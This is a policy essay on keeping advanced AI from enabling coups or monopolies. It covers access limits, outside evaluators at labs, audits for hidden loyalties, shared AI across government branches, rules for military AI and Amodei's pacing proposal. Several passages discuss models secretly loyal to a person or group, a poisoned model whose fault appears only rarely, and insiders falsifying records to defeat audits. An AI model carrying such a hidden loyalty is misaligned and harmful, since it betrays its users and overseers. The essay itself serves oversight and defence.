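Giving many people access to powerful AI is the obvious way to prevent a monopoly, but some of those people will be dangerous. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attempt mass murder. At that rate, the expected number of attackers is 1,000 among a billion users and 0.01 among 10,000 vetted users. The vetted group is far safer by this measure, but one bad member could do more damage if nobody outside the group had AI good enough to resist.

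The right amount of access depends on what the AI can do. If defenders can use an ability as well as attackers can, as with finding and repairing software flaws, sharing it widely may make everyone safer once defenders have had it for a while. But it makes sense to restrict help with designing a biological weapon, even in a model that is otherwise open to everyone, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than an attack takes to start.

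Drago and Laine want societies to prepare for such attacks, partly because fear of them strengthens the case for central control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar look for a middle course, in which developers share their best systems with several institutions rather than with everyone. That would prevent a monopoly without giving large numbers of would-be murderers access to the systems, but somebody would have to choose the institutions.

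### Outside testing and audits for hidden loyalties

One proposed check is to let outsiders work inside AI companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes Amodei's offer to give independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, desks, badges and computers at Anthropic. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks.

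Unless a law requires the arrangement, Anthropic enforces it on itself and could end it. Evaluators who work with the staff every day may also come to share their views. Testing what a model can do does not show who is using it. To detect a plot, evaluators would need records of how leaders use the best internal models, and the right to report to someone outside the company, such as a congressional committee.

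An audit for hidden loyalties would check whether a model secretly favours some person or group. Auditors could test its behaviour, examine its weights and search its training data. If each method had an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it would be 87.5% (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), which might deter an insider from planting one. But if all three methods depended on records that the insider had falsified, the chance could be much lower. Ordinary testing might also miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, like the fault in the poisoned model in the Pentagon case.

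A company's leaders cannot be the only auditors if they are among the suspects. A rival company has the skill but might exaggerate faults, and a government might want to keep a hidden loyalty for its own use. Two auditors with different interests would be harder to corrupt than one. They would also need to confirm that the army runs the same model they examined, which they could do by comparing the two models' *hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file of weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight.

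### Sharing AI between branches of government

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies. They want the four to check one another, much as branches of government do under a constitution. The plan assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little to people who don't live in one. Treating AI as a separate power could also let its owners blame it for their own decisions, even though the proposal does not treat AI as a person.

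One practical check would be to give Congress, the courts and independent watchdogs AI as good as the president's. A congressional analyst could use it to check whether a department's new AI system followed the law or only the wishes of the department's head. Congress could enforce this through its control of the budget. The check would fail if the executive withheld the necessary data, or if every branch used a model secretly loyal to the same person or group.

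Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic works against this by leaving fewer suppliers. Even with enough suppliers, good analysis might help Congress learn of a coup earlier, but stopping it would still require armed forces that obeyed the law.

### Rules on military use

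The most important proposed rule for armed forces is that developers build military AI to follow the law and to refuse unlawful orders against the country's own institutions, even from a president. Lawmakers could also require several people in separate commands to approve any major change to these systems. Military lawyers, courts and Congress would enforce these rules.

Secrecy makes such rules hard to enforce, since even a supplier like Anthropic cannot see what the military does with its model. Human approval is also a weak check if the person has only seconds to decide. The hardest problem is disagreement about the law. A legitimate government may need force to stop an armed revolt, so an AI that refused every order to use force at home would also be dangerous. Two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and the AI would need a rule for whom to obey until a court decided. Standing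 down would often be safest, but it would help whichever side had more human soldiers.

### Public AI infrastructure

Publicly owned computers and models could give universities, courts and small companies AI that no private supplier could withdraw. Legislatures would have to fund them and appoint independent managers. Otherwise the executive might control them, which would add to the power they were meant to balance. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a better example to follow, because it answers to many governments and publishes its work.

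The other weakness of a public service is size, since even Europe's JUPITER supercomputer is too small to keep up with the leading companies. A public service could run open-weight models much sooner than it could train a frontier model. Running open-weight models would protect users from being cut off, but not from someone with a much better secret model.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

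In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers and societies can change the probability of an AI disaster. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs, and that lets the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor.

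The wait would cap such generations at four to six a year, however fast AI became at research. This would make it harder for one group to pull far ahead before anyone else understood what that group had, though the wait is not aimed specifically at coups. A government agency would enforce the wait and would need to inspect models the public had never seen.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law, including delaying training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the first stage of training its next model has moved from November to January, and new models that advance the frontier cannot be used for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Infobae had objected in September that Anthropic was only offering to let others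 monitor it, while any real slowdown depended on other companies and governments. The delay partly answers that objection, though six weeks is a small part of what Amodei thinks is necessary.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation for their own benefit. Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had faced this accusation.

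The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of $2 trillion, so it has a great deal to gain from rules that suit it. Fixed costs also favour large firms. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 20% at a start-up earning $100 million.

But rules that apply only to frontier labs would spare most start-ups, and a waiting period hurts the leader most. Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could use up most of a lead if a competitor escaped the rule. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws, whereas a company trying to avoid regulation would probably support one. thezvi instead objects that even Anthropic's best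 practices remain far too weak.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This objection matters more for the danger of a coup, since a president who wanted a monopoly could have the agency block every company except a loyal one. That would be harder if the agency had to publish its standards, companies could appeal quickly to a court, and the president could not freely dismiss commissioners. Congress would have to create these protections while the government still depends on people who can refuse its orders.
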